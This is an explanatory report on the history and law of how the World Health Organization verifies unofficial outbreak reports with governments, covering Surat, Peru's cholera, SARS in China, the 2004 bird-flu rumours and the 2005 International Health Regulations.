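# How WHO acts on unofficial outbreak reports and questions governments, and whether an AI body could do the same

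## Why governments hide outbreaks, and what WHO could do about it before 1997

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Its constitution came into force in 1948, and its member states govern it through a yearly meeting, the World Health Assembly. The Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that object before a deadline. The main example is the International Health Regulations (IHR), which cover the international spread of disease. The Assembly rewrote them in 2005 and amended them in 2024. They bind 196 countries, including the 194 WHO members, according to WHO's online overview, *International Health Regulations*. Among other things, they require a government to tell WHO about events on its territory that could endanger other countries, and to answer when WHO asks about such an event after hearing of it from someone else.

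Governments' duty to answer WHO is the newer of the two and did not exist before 2005. The reasons for it come from the decades when WHO had to wait for governments to report outbreaks.

Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, use the term "state party" for a country that accepts the International Health Regulations (IHR) as binding. Hospitals, laboratories and newspapers are not state parties, but they may also know about an outbreak, so news of one can reach WHO in two ways. An official notification is a report that the state itself sends to WHO. An unofficial report is information that arrives by any route other than a state's notification or consultation, such as a press story, a doctor's email or a message from a charity in the field (the IHR call these "other reports"). In September 1994, India's health ministry officially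 notified WHO of suspected plague in the city of Surat. Television pictures of people in cloth masks fleeing the city would count today as an unofficial report. Official notifications are not always more accurate than unofficial reports, but the two differ in who sends them and what the sender stands to lose.

### The price of reporting

India stood to lose a great deal. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, a 2000 paper by Cash and Narasimhan, describes what happened. On 20 September 1994 the Civil Hospital in Surat admitted seven patients with a pneumonia-like illness, and two of them died within a day. Sputum samples contained rod-shaped bacteria resembling those that cause plague. Laboratory confirmation was a week away, and officials chose to declare an outbreak without it. Within three days the media were reporting the story, and it soon spread worldwide. As many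 as 500,000 people fled Surat and the surrounding area. The ministry notified WHO, as the regulations required, examined departing travellers for symptoms and fumigated outgoing cargo.

Other governments restricted trade and travel anyway. Bangladesh stopped goods and people at the border before any laboratory had confirmed a case in western India. Countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean halted flights within a week. Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates refused Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods at its ports. Airports abroad held up Indian travellers, quarantined some and sent others home, which the regulations forbade. WHO had asked for no restrictions. In October, after its specialists had visited India, it called for an end to those that some countries were still enforcing, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *India Plague Epidemic Called 'Limited Outbreak'*.

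WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), a paper on the reform of the regulations, puts India's loss from the plague outbreak at an estimated US$1.7 billion. Cash and Narasimhan, who rely on other reports, put it at over US$2 billion. These figures show little more than the order of magnitude of the loss. Official reports gave 52 deaths and 876 cases, which doctors had diagnosed from clinical signs. WHO's team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat but no evidence of person-to-person spread in the major cities. A later Indian report found that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard. India therefore suffered these losses even though the extent of the plague remained open to argument.

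The penalties also didn't match the danger. Cash and Narasimhan point out that Peru and Viet Nam reported more confirmed plague than India in 1993 and 1994, yet nobody restricted trade or travel with them. They conclude that media coverage drove the reaction to Surat, and they expected other governments to report less as a result. That prediction is hard to test because outbreaks that governments successfully hide can't be counted.

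A government decides whether to report an outbreak based on the losses it expects, which can be far higher than the actual losses. When cholera broke out in Peru in January 1991, officials and business associations estimated losses of up to US$1 billion, mostly in exports. In *The Economic Impact of the Cholera Epidemic in Peru*, a study for the US Agency for International Development, Suárez and Bradford (1993) compared these estimates with the trade figures. They put lost exports in 1991 at only US$8.1 million, mainly perishable goods in transit in the first weeks. Exports of fishmeal, the chief product under suspicion, had risen. The bans had been shorter and narrower than people feared. The European Economic Community, for example, stopped Peruvian food imports on 11 February but agreed on 19 March to admit most goods that carried a sanitary certificate.

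Their figure for tourism, US$15.4 million, is less certain. They assumed that cholera accounted for no more than a fifth of that year's fall in tourist income, and that terrorism and Peru's high prices explained most of the rest. Another economist, M. Petrera, assumed something close to four fifths and arrived at about US$85 million. Even with her figure, losses from exports and tourism together come to less than a tenth of the billion dollars that officials had talked about. When the first samples come back from the laboratory, a health minister cannot know whether the losses will be ruinous or modest.

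No treaty can prevent all the economic harm that follows a reported outbreak, because some of it comes from private choices. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (2021) separates the restrictions that states impose from the decisions of individuals and companies to stay away. Countries without any cases can suffer too, as African tourism did after the Ebola outbreak of the mid-2010s, so a government's neighbours may also prefer that it not report. Some diseases also carry a stigma. Cholera spreads where water and sewerage are bad, and *Influences of community engagement and health system strengthening for cholera control* (2023) describes how this association with backwardness can discourage a country from reporting it. Fear of sanctions continued after the old rules ended. *Epidemiology of Cholera in the Philippines* (2015) names trade and travel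 sanctions as a deterrent to accurate reporting in the Philippines and elsewhere in Asia.

Governments also hide outbreaks for domestic political reasons. A ruling party can lose the public's confidence over an epidemic, and announcing one can itself do harm. The crowds that left Surat could have carried plague to other Indian cities, as the authorities feared at the time. A minister who keeps quiet to prevent panic may sincerely believe that this protects people.

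Sometimes a government is silent because it doesn't know about an outbreak, not because it is hiding one. LeDuc (1998), in *International cooperation*, summarises a talk on the lessons of Surat by V. Ramalingaswami of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences. He said that India had not seen plague for years and was ill-prepared to diagnose it, and that its young clinicians had no experience of recognising or treating it. Cash and Narasimhan write that developing countries in general largely lack the trained staff, laboratories and money for surveillance. In Surat, poor diagnosis led to too many cases being counted, because officials used a loose definition to avoid missing anyone, but when no doctor suspects the disease, no cases are recorded at all.

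When a government doesn't report an outbreak, WHO's headquarters in Geneva can't tell from the silence whether the government is unaware of it or hiding it. A question from outside is useful either way, because it tells an unaware ministry that it should investigate and shows a ministry hiding the outbreak that others have heard about it.

### The regulations of 1969

In the early 1990s WHO had no recognised procedure for asking a government about an unofficial outbreak report. Its rules grew out of nineteenth-century negotiations over quarantine. After cholera overran Europe between 1830 and 1847, governments met in Paris in 1851 for the first International Sanitary Conference. Several conventions followed, but poorer countries were already not reporting diseases because they feared the consequences. WHO's members adopted the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951 and renamed them the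 International Health Regulations in 1969. Their stated purpose was maximum security against the spread of disease with minimum interference with world traffic.

*International Health Regulations* (1971), the United Nations treaty-series printing of the 1969 text, names four diseases: cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. Smallpox came off the list after its eradication in the late 1970s, leaving three in the 1990s. A government with an outbreak of Ebola, or of a disease no laboratory had yet identified, had no duty under these rules to notify anyone.

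The national health administration had to notify WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of a first case of a listed disease, and to name the infected area within the next 24 hours. It then had to report the source of the disease, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the precautions taken, and update the counts at least weekly until the epidemic ended. It also had to report separately each week on towns next to a port or airport. WHO had to pass all this on to every other health administration. The first 24 hours began only when the national administration learned of the case, so the state was not late if a hospital or province had kept the news to itself.

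In exchange, the regulations limited what other countries could do to travellers and goods from the infected area. WHO reasoned that without a limit they would overreact and harm the country that had reported. The limit did little to restrain governments during the Surat outbreak. Under the plague rules, as Cash and Narasimhan set them out, an aircraft from an infected area counted as healthy on arrival unless it had carried a human case, there were signs of unusual deaths among rats, or someone on board had left the infected area without quarantine. India had met its obligations, but its trading partners broke theirs by cancelling flights regardless, and WHO had no power to enforce the rules.

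The rules also gave governments no provisional or confidential way to report an outbreak. WHO automatically published notified cases of the three diseases in its bulletin, the *Weekly Epidemiological Record*, so a ministry that was still unsure what it was dealing with had to either report it publicly or say nothing.

If a government said nothing, WHO could do very little. Baker and Fidler write that the 1969 rules allowed WHO to use only information from states parties, and WHO listed dependence on the affected country's notification among the rules' major constraints. The wording of the rules is a little looser. Under Article 11, WHO was to share, "when appropriate", additional data available through its own surveillance programme, and to tell other states when a required weekly return had not arrived. A determined official might have used these clauses to do more. But the articles on notification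 do not mention the press, charities or private doctors, and they base WHO's annual report on what states send in and on "any other official information". WHO could investigate an outbreak on the spot only if the disease was on the list, the threat to other countries was serious and the government concerned consented.

If someone in Geneva read in a newspaper about cholera in a country that had reported none, WHO had the right to ask that country's health administration about it directly. The ministry was free not to reply, and it was doubtful at best whether WHO could then warn anyone else based on the newspaper report. Reporting exposed a government to losses that nobody would compensate, and it lost little by staying silent as long as the outbreak remained hidden. These incentives were very poorly suited to early warning, but the drafters had written the rules for quarantine and for ships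 that took weeks to arrive.

### The decision to revise

In May 1995, eight months after Surat, the World Health Assembly passed resolution WHA48.7, which called for a revision of the regulations. According to Baker and Fidler, the resurgence of infectious diseases in the first half of the 1990s had exposed the regulations' limits, and they had lost their relevance by then, if not earlier. The first proposed remedy was notification by syndrome, which a meeting of experts decided to pursue in December 1995. States would report patterns of symptoms as well as named diseases. This would have widened the list of what states had to report, but WHO would still have had to wait for their reports.

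The other half appears in WHO's 2002 paper, which proposes that WHO use unofficial information and that states be obliged to respond when WHO asks about it. Its argument is more practical than moral. With electronic communications, news of an outbreak often becomes public before even an efficient administration has had time to notify WHO, and other countries may close their borders because of a rumour. A quick answer to WHO could then spare the affected country some of the damage. The Assembly adopted the finished revision only in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. By then WHO had been questioning governments for years without waiting for permission.

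Under the resulting procedure, WHO staff first pick up a signal, which is unchecked information that may point to an event. They screen it for credibility and danger to other countries. If it passes, WHO sends a verification request to the state's national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times, and the state must respond within 24 hours. In the IHR, "verification" means the state's own confirmation, without outside inspection. WHO then assesses the information it has, even if the state gave no useful answer, and decides what to share with other states.

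## 1997 to 2004: WHO questions governments before it has the legal power

Early in 1997 WHO began to follow up reports of outbreaks no matter who had sent them. A team in Geneva collected the reports, picked out those that might matter to other countries and had WHO's local offices question the governments concerned. WHO called this outbreak verification. No treaty yet obliged the governments to answer. The fullest account is *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000), in which WHO's own staff describe the methods and results of the first two years.

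### Where the reports came from

The team took reports from national health institutes, WHO's regional and country offices, other United Nations agencies, charities, newspapers, television and radio. By the late 1990s many first reports appeared online, and two services in particular brought these to Geneva.

The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, or ProMED, is an email list that started in 1994. By 2001 the International Society for Infectious Diseases was sponsoring it. Anyone could subscribe for free, and a doctor or traveller could send in news that no newspaper had printed.

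Health Canada, the Canadian health ministry, developed the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which WHO used from 1997. Its software searched news wires, newspapers and discussion groups for key words, covering about 600 sources in 2000 and over 950 by 2003. People then sorted the results. According to WHO's briefing of 20 May 2003, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)*, GPHIN picked up more than 18,000 items a day, of which around 200 merited further analysis by WHO.

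GPHIN could find only what somebody had already published. Heymann and Rodier (2001) write in *Hot Spots in a Wired World* that it scanned English and French sources, and for several years it covered only those two languages. It would miss an outbreak covered only by the Chinese press until an English or French outlet reported it. Even so, Heymann and Rodier report that GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. WHO's 2003 briefing gives a lower share, about 40% of the 200 to 250 outbreaks that WHO verified each year.

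WHO's totals for this period also differ. In May 2001 WHO announced that it had verified over 800 outbreaks of international importance in four years, but the 2003 briefing gives a total of 538 outbreaks of international concern investigated between January 1998 and March 2002. Presumably WHO used different thresholds for what to count. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough guide to GPHIN's importance.

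### From a rumour to a question

WHO did not question governments about most of the reports it received. An event qualified for follow-up if it had a serious impact on health or was causing unexpectedly high rates of illness and death, if it could spread across borders, if it might interfere with international travel or trade, or if the country was likely to need help from abroad. Ebola and cholera almost always qualified, and whether other diseases did depended on the circumstances. The travel and trade criterion also gave WHO grounds to look into rumours that were probably false, since even a false rumour can lead a country to close its border.

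When an event passed, the team put together what it knew about the disease's usual level in that country and earlier outbreaks there. It emailed this to a designated contact in one of WHO's regional offices. The regional office asked the national health authorities to confirm the details, usually through WHO's representative in the country. The Geneva team could also ask organisations in the field, such as the Red Cross or Médecins Sans Frontières. Once answers came back, the team decided whether there was an outbreak, meaning more cases than expected in that population over that period.

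The ministry therefore received the question from someone it already worked with. WHO also routinely offered technical help during verification, from laboratory advice to a field team. This was one of the few inducements it had. Another was its ability to calm the press. In October 2001 the media reported that the largest outbreak ever of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever had struck Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. A WHO epidemiologist in Pakistan investigated within 24 hours, WHO published the facts on its website, and several news organisations corrected their stories. Heymann and Rodier also cite Uganda, which told WHO about its first suspected Ebola cases in 2000 as soon as it detected them. WHO issued 42 updates over the five months of the epidemic, and the country's borders never closed. That could have somewhat reassured a minister who remembered what India had lost over Surat, although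 one well-handled epidemic is weak evidence that openness benefits a country.

WHO also had to decide whom to tell while it waited for an answer. Every week it emailed an Outbreak Verification List to about 800 subscribers: its own staff, other UN agencies, national health authorities, training programmes for field epidemiologists, and charities. The list included outbreaks that no government had confirmed, while WHO's public web page, Disease Outbreak News, included only officially confirmed ones. The restricted list got around the 1969 rules' limits on such warnings. It let other governments learn of a suspected outbreak early without WHO publicly accusing the government concerned.

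Critics objected that this secrecy left the public waiting. Grein and colleagues answer that WHO released information as soon as it had verified it, and that the delay kept it from releasing inaccurate information. The list gave informants less protection. Heymann and Rodier write that each entry gave the source of the report, the place, and the numbers of cases and deaths. Identifying a newspaper story as the source did no harm, but a hospital doctor would have had reason to hesitate before reporting, since health ministries were among the subscribers. WHO had no explicit rule on source confidentiality until 2005.

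### The first two years

Between 1 July 1997 and 1 July 1999 the team put 246 outbreaks on the list. Cholera accounted for 78 of them, acute haemorrhagic fevers for 24 and acute diarrhoeal diseases for 22. Africa had 43% of the outbreaks. Countries in complex emergencies, such as war combined with the collapse of public services, had 49%, and industrialised countries had 2%. That last share was low partly because WHO assumed rich countries could manage on their own.

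Unofficial sources supplied the first report of 71% of the listed outbreaks. Official sources supplied the other 29%, but Grein and colleagues count WHO's own network among them, so the share that governments reported first must have been smaller. Unofficial sources also supplied more first reports than official ones in every region and for every disease, including the three that states had a legal duty to notify. Governments may not have broken the rule in every case, because a newspaper can report an outbreak before a ministry's 24 hours to notify WHO are up. But if WHO had waited for official notifications, it would have learned of most of these outbreaks later or not at all.

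WHO failed to substantiate only two of the 246 listed rumours, or 0.8%. The team also looked into 69 events that it did not list. Of these, 58 were either not outbreaks or not internationally important. Four were unsubstantiated: two reports of smallpox, one of yellow fever and one of viral haemorrhagic fever. The team could not complete its follow-up of the other seven. When it later reassessed the 62 resolved events, it found none that it should have listed.

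The team followed up 315 events and failed to reach a conclusion on only seven, about 2%. That is a very good record for a procedure that no government had to cooperate with. But Grein and colleagues do not say how many governments answered, how fully they answered, or how often the confirmation came from a charity or a WHO office instead. They also do not say how many reports the team discarded at the start. If a government convincingly denied a real outbreak, the team would have counted that outbreak as an unsubstantiated rumour.

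The results on speed are more modest. The team knew the date of onset for 134 outbreaks, 55% of the total. For these, the median time from the start of the outbreak to WHO's first report of it was 18 days, with a range of 1 to 215. The median was about two weeks for haemorrhagic fevers, anthrax and cholera, but over 50 days for acute respiratory syndrome and meningococcal disease. WHO usually verified an important event within 48 hours of receiving a report, so most of the delay came before the report arrived.

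The delay was also much the same whether the first report came from an official or an unofficial source. The advantage of unofficial sources in this period was the number of outbreaks they brought to WHO's attention, and Grein and colleagues offer no evidence that these sources were faster. They also warn that the system depended on places with journalists and internet connections. They thought few important outbreaks remained known only locally but had no way to count them.

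### Did unofficial sources go public sooner?

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) examined 398 outbreaks that WHO had reported in Disease Outbreak News between 1996 and 2009, using ProMED's archive to find who first told the public about each one. The analysis excluded outbreaks with missing information, mostly those without a known start date, which left 266. Governmental sources were first in 163 of these, at a median of 33 days after the outbreak began. Non-governmental sources were first in the other 103, at a median of 23 days. The two medians come from different outbreaks, so the ten-day difference does not show that unofficial sources were ten days ahead of governments on the same outbreak.

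The ten-day difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.200), so chance could easily have produced it. After Mondor and colleagues adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, non-governmental reports took 0.95 times as long as governmental ones (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.18). The data are compatible with unofficial sources being almost a quarter faster or nearly a fifth slower. Mondor and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small sample and believe the effect is real. They may be right that unofficial sources are faster, but a ratio of 0.95 would amount to a lead of about two days, and a larger sample would not necessarily show a lead of ten.

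Because the design compares one group of outbreaks with another, it also can't show how long a ministry waited to acknowledge an outbreak that the press had already reported. Every outbreak in the sample eventually appeared on a page that WHO, at least in the page's early years, reserved for officially confirmed events. The sample therefore leaves out outbreaks that governments successfully hid, for which an unofficial report would have mattered most.

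The same study found that governments were first in 61% of outbreaks, while WHO's own figures put unofficial sources first in 71%. The two studies measured different things. Grein and colleagues recorded how news first reached WHO, while Mondor and colleagues recorded who first made it public, and they classed local health officials, hospitals and laboratories as governmental. A newspaper story quoting a provincial health officer could therefore count as unofficial in the first study and governmental in the second. Often someone within the state already knew about the outbreak, but WHO learned of it from the press before the national ministry reported it.

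The time governments took to go public fell by about 6% a year over the period, a statistically significant trend. Competition from unofficial sources may have contributed, but Mondor and colleagues could not test this with their data.

### The resolution of 2001

The World Health Assembly first gave the new practice political support in May 2001, in *Global health security*, a resolution on epidemic alert and response. The resolution urged states to take an active part, with WHO and other technical partners, in verifying information about health emergencies of international concern. It also urged each state to designate a focal point for the regulations. The resolution was only a recommendation, so a ministry that ignored WHO's questions still broke no rule.

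WHO's staff interpreted the resolution broadly. Heymann and Rodier wrote that same year that WHO was "now in a position to use information" that governments had not officially communicated. The resolution does not mention unofficial reports. Verification arguably implies them, since there would be little to verify if governments were the only source, and the Assembly knew how WHO had been working since 1997. But a government that objected to a question based on a press story could have correctly pointed out that no text gave WHO permission to ask it. WHO remained careful and continued to confer with governments in confidence and to seek their agreement before it mounted an international response.

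### SARS in Guangdong

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was previously unknown. In May 2003 WHO estimated that it killed 14% to 15% of patients. The first known case occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province in southern China. In early January 2003 two patients in Heyuan, another city in the province, infected several workers at their hospital. Provincial investigators then found clusters in six more municipalities, and on 3 February the province made reporting of atypical pneumonia mandatory.

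Little of this reached the doctors who needed it. Time's *Stalking a Killer* describes a patient who arrived at a hospital in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, in late January. Doctors from that city had already diagnosed atypical pneumonia in Heyuan, but the patient's doctor had not heard of it and could only guess that the disease was new. The patient died after infecting others. China's government had no duty to tell WHO, because the new disease was not on the 1969 list.

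According to WHO's briefing, GPHIN provided some of the earliest alerts to the outbreak, but WHO received no official report of it until February. On 10 February a ProMED subscriber asked whether anyone had heard of an epidemic in Guangzhou, where an acquaintance had said that people were dying and hospitals had closed. Hitt notes in *Early inklings about SARS* that this message circulated worldwide a day before China first told WHO about the outbreak. On 11 February, 87 days after the first known case, the health ministry reported 305 cases of an acute respiratory syndrome in Guangdong, with five deaths.

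On 12 February WHO learned that the outbreak had affected six municipalities and that tests for influenza viruses were negative. On 14 February it heard that the disease was consistent with atypical pneumonia and that the outbreak was coming under control, according to the secretariat's report to the Assembly, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). WHO added two epidemiologists to its Beijing office to find out more, but it did not get permission to send a team to Guangdong until 2 April.

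The reassurance was wrong. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel while ill. By WHO's count, he infected at least 12 other guests and visitors on his floor, and they carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto and into Hong Kong's hospitals. In *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*, Fleck traces some 4,000 cases and 550 deaths outside mainland China and Taiwan to that one visit.

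The alarm that led to a global response came from Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Hanoi, Viet Nam. He had been helping a private hospital with several unusual pneumonia cases, and he notified WHO's regional office on 28 February. By 11 March at least 20 hospital workers in Hanoi and 23 in Hong Kong were ill. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Three days later, with more than 150 cases reported, it named the disease and issued emergency travel recommendations to travellers, doctors and health authorities.

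In late March, China sent updated figures for Guangdong, and WHO's staff concluded that the earlier pneumonia cases had been SARS. On 2 April, the day the team received its permission, WHO advised travellers to consider postponing all but essential journeys to Hong Kong and Guangdong. Davies (2017) notes in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response* that WHO told the public at the time that many questions about the Guangdong outbreak were still open. The 1969 regulations did not provide for such advice, and the losses to tourism and trade began before any government had agreed that WHO could cause them.

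### The Beijing count

On 3 April China's health minister said that Beijing had 12 SARS cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in the city, knew from colleagues that this was false. He wrote to two television stations, but neither broadcast his letter. On 8 April an American news magazine published his signed statement that a single military hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died.

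Anyone who could get into the hospital could check this claim, and WHO had a team in Beijing. The team visited military hospitals in mid-April and said publicly on 16 April that the city's figures left out patients there. One member guessed that Beijing had 100 to 200 probable cases. On 20 April the government announced 339 confirmed cases in the city, up from its previous count of 37. The health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts the same day. Three days after the government corrected its figures, WHO extended its travel advice to Beijing, causing economic harm that the city had avoided while it was underreporting cases.

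Davies describes how WHO used non-state reports from inside and outside China to ask China's government to recheck its cases, and how it rebuked the government for concealing the extent of the epidemic. She notes that this was controversial. WHO had been questioning governments based on such reports for six years, but usually in private and about outbreaks in countries that wanted its help.

### What moved the Chinese government

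The unofficial reports may have prompted the government to acknowledge the outbreak in February, but the dates do not support crediting them with everything that followed. The ministry wrote to WHO a day after the ProMED message, and a government has less reason to keep an outbreak secret once it has been reported on an international mailing list. But panic was already spreading in Guangdong, so the authorities also needed to say something at home. The timing alone does not show which of these motives led the ministry to write.

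Whatever prompted it, China's February answer was of limited use. It came within a day of WHO's question, but it gave a number of cases and a false reassurance. Hospitals in Hong Kong and Hanoi went on treating SARS patients without protecting their staff, and the outside world had no effective warning for another month. The evidence for that warning came from nurses and doctors who fell sick in other countries, and one of WHO's own employees passed it on.

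Access to Guangdong also came only after the disease had spread abroad. Walgate's *Guangdong doctor linked to SARS outbreak* reported during the epidemic that China had only recently agreed to share data and samples with WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control. By then, other governments had deaths in their own countries and could put pressure on Beijing directly, and WHO had shown that it would issue travel warnings without anyone's consent. WHO had neither source of pressure behind it when it asked about Guangdong in February.

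Jiang's disclosure is the best case for the power of an unofficial report, because it named a specific hospital. Foreign governments could demand honesty from Beijing in general terms, but they did not know which hospital to ask about. Once Jiang had named one, the WHO team could ask a specific question, look for itself and contradict the official count in public. The same letter would probably have achieved less in January, when WHO had no team in the city and there was no epidemic in Toronto. This sequence suggests that Jiang and WHO needed each other, but China's leaders kept no public record of why they changed course, so nobody can say how much of the recount was due to Jiang, to WHO or to the fear of further economic loss.

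By 17 May mainland China had reported 5,209 of the world's 7,761 probable cases. Viet Nam, which had promptly reported its cases and asked for WHO's help, stopped local transmission on 28 April, before any other country.

### What the Assembly authorised in May 2003

The World Health Assembly adopted two overlapping resolutions in Geneva on 28 May, during the epidemic. Only one deals with unofficial reports. *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), numbered WHA56.29, urged states to report cases promptly and transparently and to give WHO the information it requested. It also asked WHO to classify affected areas in a way that minimized public misunderstanding and economic harm, which reads like a complaint about the travel advice.

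WHO's authority to use reports from sources other than official notifications comes from WHA56.28, the World Health Assembly's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), which asked the Director-General to take such reports into account and validate them by established epidemiological principles. It also asked the Director-General to alert the international community, when necessary, to a threat that might seriously endanger neighbouring countries or international health. WHO had to inform the government concerned first, but the text does not require that government's consent. However, WHO was to work out the criteria and procedures for such alerts jointly with the member states.

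The third request was to work with national authorities to judge how severe a threat was and whether control measures were adequate, if necessary by sending a WHO team to conduct on-the-spot studies. But the secretariat's report had proposed such studies "with the cooperation of the government concerned", and the resolution gave WHO no right to enter a country that refused. A future team could still have to wait for a permit, as the Guangdong team had.

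WHO described the resolution in two different ways on consecutive days. WHO's *SARS resolution approved, situation in Taiwan* (2003), published on 27 May after delegates had approved the text, calls the use of unofficial information and the on-the-spot studies "newly authorized functions". WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), published a day later, states that the resolution "confirms and underlines" an authority that WHO already had. If the first description is correct, WHO had spent six years asking questions without authorisation. The second description would suit WHO if it preferred not to admit this.

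WHO had long been questioning governments about unofficial reports, and no state had stopped it, but until its resolution of May 2003 the World Health Assembly had never explicitly said that WHO should act on reports from outside governments. After that, a health ministry could no longer plausibly object that a question was improper because it was based on a newspaper report. The ministry could still decline to answer, because the resolution was not binding. States accepted a binding duty to answer only in the International Health Regulations of 2005.

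### Rumours of bird flu, 2004

The next test came within eight months, when fourteen people with severe respiratory illness entered hospitals in Viet Nam in January 2004. Samples from three of them contained H5N1, an influenza virus that normally infects only birds. WHO issued an international alert on 13 January. Rumours multiplied, and WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific, in Manila, appointed an officer to find them and follow each one up. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 20 January to 26 February.

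The officer searched the press and email discussion groups, regularly contacted WHO's own network, and used GPHIN, which by then also covered Chinese and Spanish. Each rumour went by email or telephone to the WHO office in the country concerned, which asked the health authorities to verify it. The authorities had to show WHO that they had investigated properly, so a bare denial was not supposed to be enough. WHO sometimes helped with laboratory tests or with shipping samples.

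The officer recorded 40 rumours about 12 countries and Hong Kong. Of these, 19 came from the media, 18 from WHO's network, two from embassy staff and one from ProMED, which had picked it up from the media. Nine of the 40, or 23%, proved true: five in China and one each in Cambodia, Japan, Laos and South Korea.

Eight of the 16 rumours about animals were true, compared with one of the 24 about people. That one concerned people in two Lao provinces who had died after eating chicken, but they were found to have died of natural causes, not bird flu. The overall share of true rumours was low partly because the officer in Manila pursued every rumour during a scare, on the principle that missing an outbreak would be worse than making an unnecessary telephone call. In the 1997 system, staff screened reports before they asked a government anything.

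True rumours took an average of 2.7 days to verify, with a range of one to five, while false ones took an average of 9.3 days and as many as 26. A positive sample can confirm an infection, but to rule one out the authorities may have to trace the patient and repeat the tests. On 8 February a newspaper reported that a 14-year-old boy had died in Hong Kong of a respiratory illness after a trip to Guangdong. Negative tests for influenza A and SARS resolved the rumour on 21 February, 13 days later. Other false rumours took less time. WHO established in two days that a German tourist back from Asia did not have bird flu, and announced this in a press release.

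A government that answered quickly and truthfully could still lose trade. Chinese authorities confirmed H5N1 in ducks in Guangxi on 28 January, two days after the rumour reached WHO, and by the next day 48 countries had banned Chinese poultry. When Cambodia confirmed an outbreak at a farm outside Phnom Penh, Thailand stopped poultry imports the same day. Samaan and colleagues regard such bans as crucial to preventing further spread, and they have a good case because the virus travels with live birds. Exporting countries faced the same kind of losses as India had in 1994, but they also received help. Cambodia got protective equipment from WHO and antiviral drugs from Japan, and two Dutch experts went to China.

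The verification times measure how long governments took to satisfy WHO. WHO had no independent way to check most of what governments told it, so an outbreak that a government successfully covered up would be counted among the 31 false rumours. Samaan and colleagues don't report any government that refused to answer, but they recommend that, in future systems, WHO decide in advance what it will do when a rumour is true, when it is false, and when the verifying authority's answer "lacks credibility".

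## 2005: what the rules allow and require, step by step

The World Health Assembly adopted the revised International Health Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they came into force in June 2007. From then on, a ministry that ignored WHO's question about an unofficial report was breaking a binding rule. The relevant provisions take up only a few pages of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), mostly in Articles 5, 9, 10 and 11, and single words in them can change what the rules allow or require.

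### From a report to a question

Article 5.4 requires WHO to collect information about events and assess whether they could spread disease across borders or interfere with international traffic. An "event" is a disease or an occurrence that could lead to disease, so WHO doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis, or even for someone to fall ill. Events can include leaks of toxic chemicals as well as infections.

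Under Article 9.1, WHO "may" take unofficial reports into account but does not have to, and a charity whose warning it disregards cannot use the IHR to make it act. If WHO does take up a report, it must assess the report by "established epidemiological principles" and then inform the state where the event is allegedly occurring. Before taking any action based on the report, WHO must consult that state and try to obtain verification. The phrase "established epidemiological principles" comes from the Assembly's 2003 resolution. The IHR define scientific evidence and scientific principles but not this phrase, so in practice the screening still depends on the judgement of WHO's staff.

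Article 9.1 requires WHO only to consult the government and "attempt" to get verification, so a government cannot stop WHO by staying silent. WHO has done its duty once it has put the question and allowed a reasonable time for a reply. Baker and Fidler see the same purpose in the permission to use outside sources, which keeps a government from blocking WHO by failing to report. Article 9.1 does not specify how long WHO must wait. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours, which suggests a minimum, though the text does not link the two.

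The article also doesn't define the "action" that has to wait. Checking the report can't count as action, because WHO must assess a report before it approaches the state. WHO may therefore presumably telephone another charity in the province first. A warning to other governments almost certainly counts as action.

For graver events, WHO has less discretion. If a report concerns an event that may constitute an emergency of international concern, Article 10.1 requires WHO to request verification and to tell the state which reports it wants verified. The "may constitute" standard is easy to meet. States must officially notify WHO of events that meet the same standard, and an annex to the IHR gives them a decision instrument, a set of questions about matters such as how serious the event is and how likely it is to spread. Baker and Fidler describe a British test that applied a 2004 draft of this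 instrument to 30 events published in 2003 in the national surveillance bulletin for England and Wales. Twelve of the 30 would have required notification, including all the potential emergencies. Baker and Fidler expect WHO to declare an emergency in only a minority of notified events, so WHO should also expect to question governments about many events that turn out to be minor.

### What the state owes within 24 hours

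WHO sends its request to the national focal point. Under Article 10.2, the state then has 24 hours to reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and to provide the "available" public health information on the event's status. A duty officer can acknowledge the request without knowing anything about the event. A state without a laboratory result doesn't have to produce one in that time, but it must pass on what it knows. The state must also give WHO the kind of detail that goes with an official notification, such as case counts, laboratory results and control measures, but Article 10.2 sets no separate deadline for this.

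A question from WHO can therefore speed up reporting considerably. Without one, the national authorities have 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO, according to Baker and Fidler, so three days can lawfully pass at the national level, on top of the time the news takes to travel up from a village. States owed WHO answers from June 2007, but they had until June 2012, with possible extensions to 2016, to build the surveillance systems that good answers depend on. The word "available" made the deadline realistic for countries with few laboratories, but it also gives a reluctant ministry an excuse to withhold information.

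The IHR call this answer "verification", although it is only the state's own word about an event on its territory. Even "inspection" in the IHR means an examination, for example of baggage, goods or facilities, by the competent authority or under its supervision. The IHR do not provide for inspections by outsiders against a government's will.

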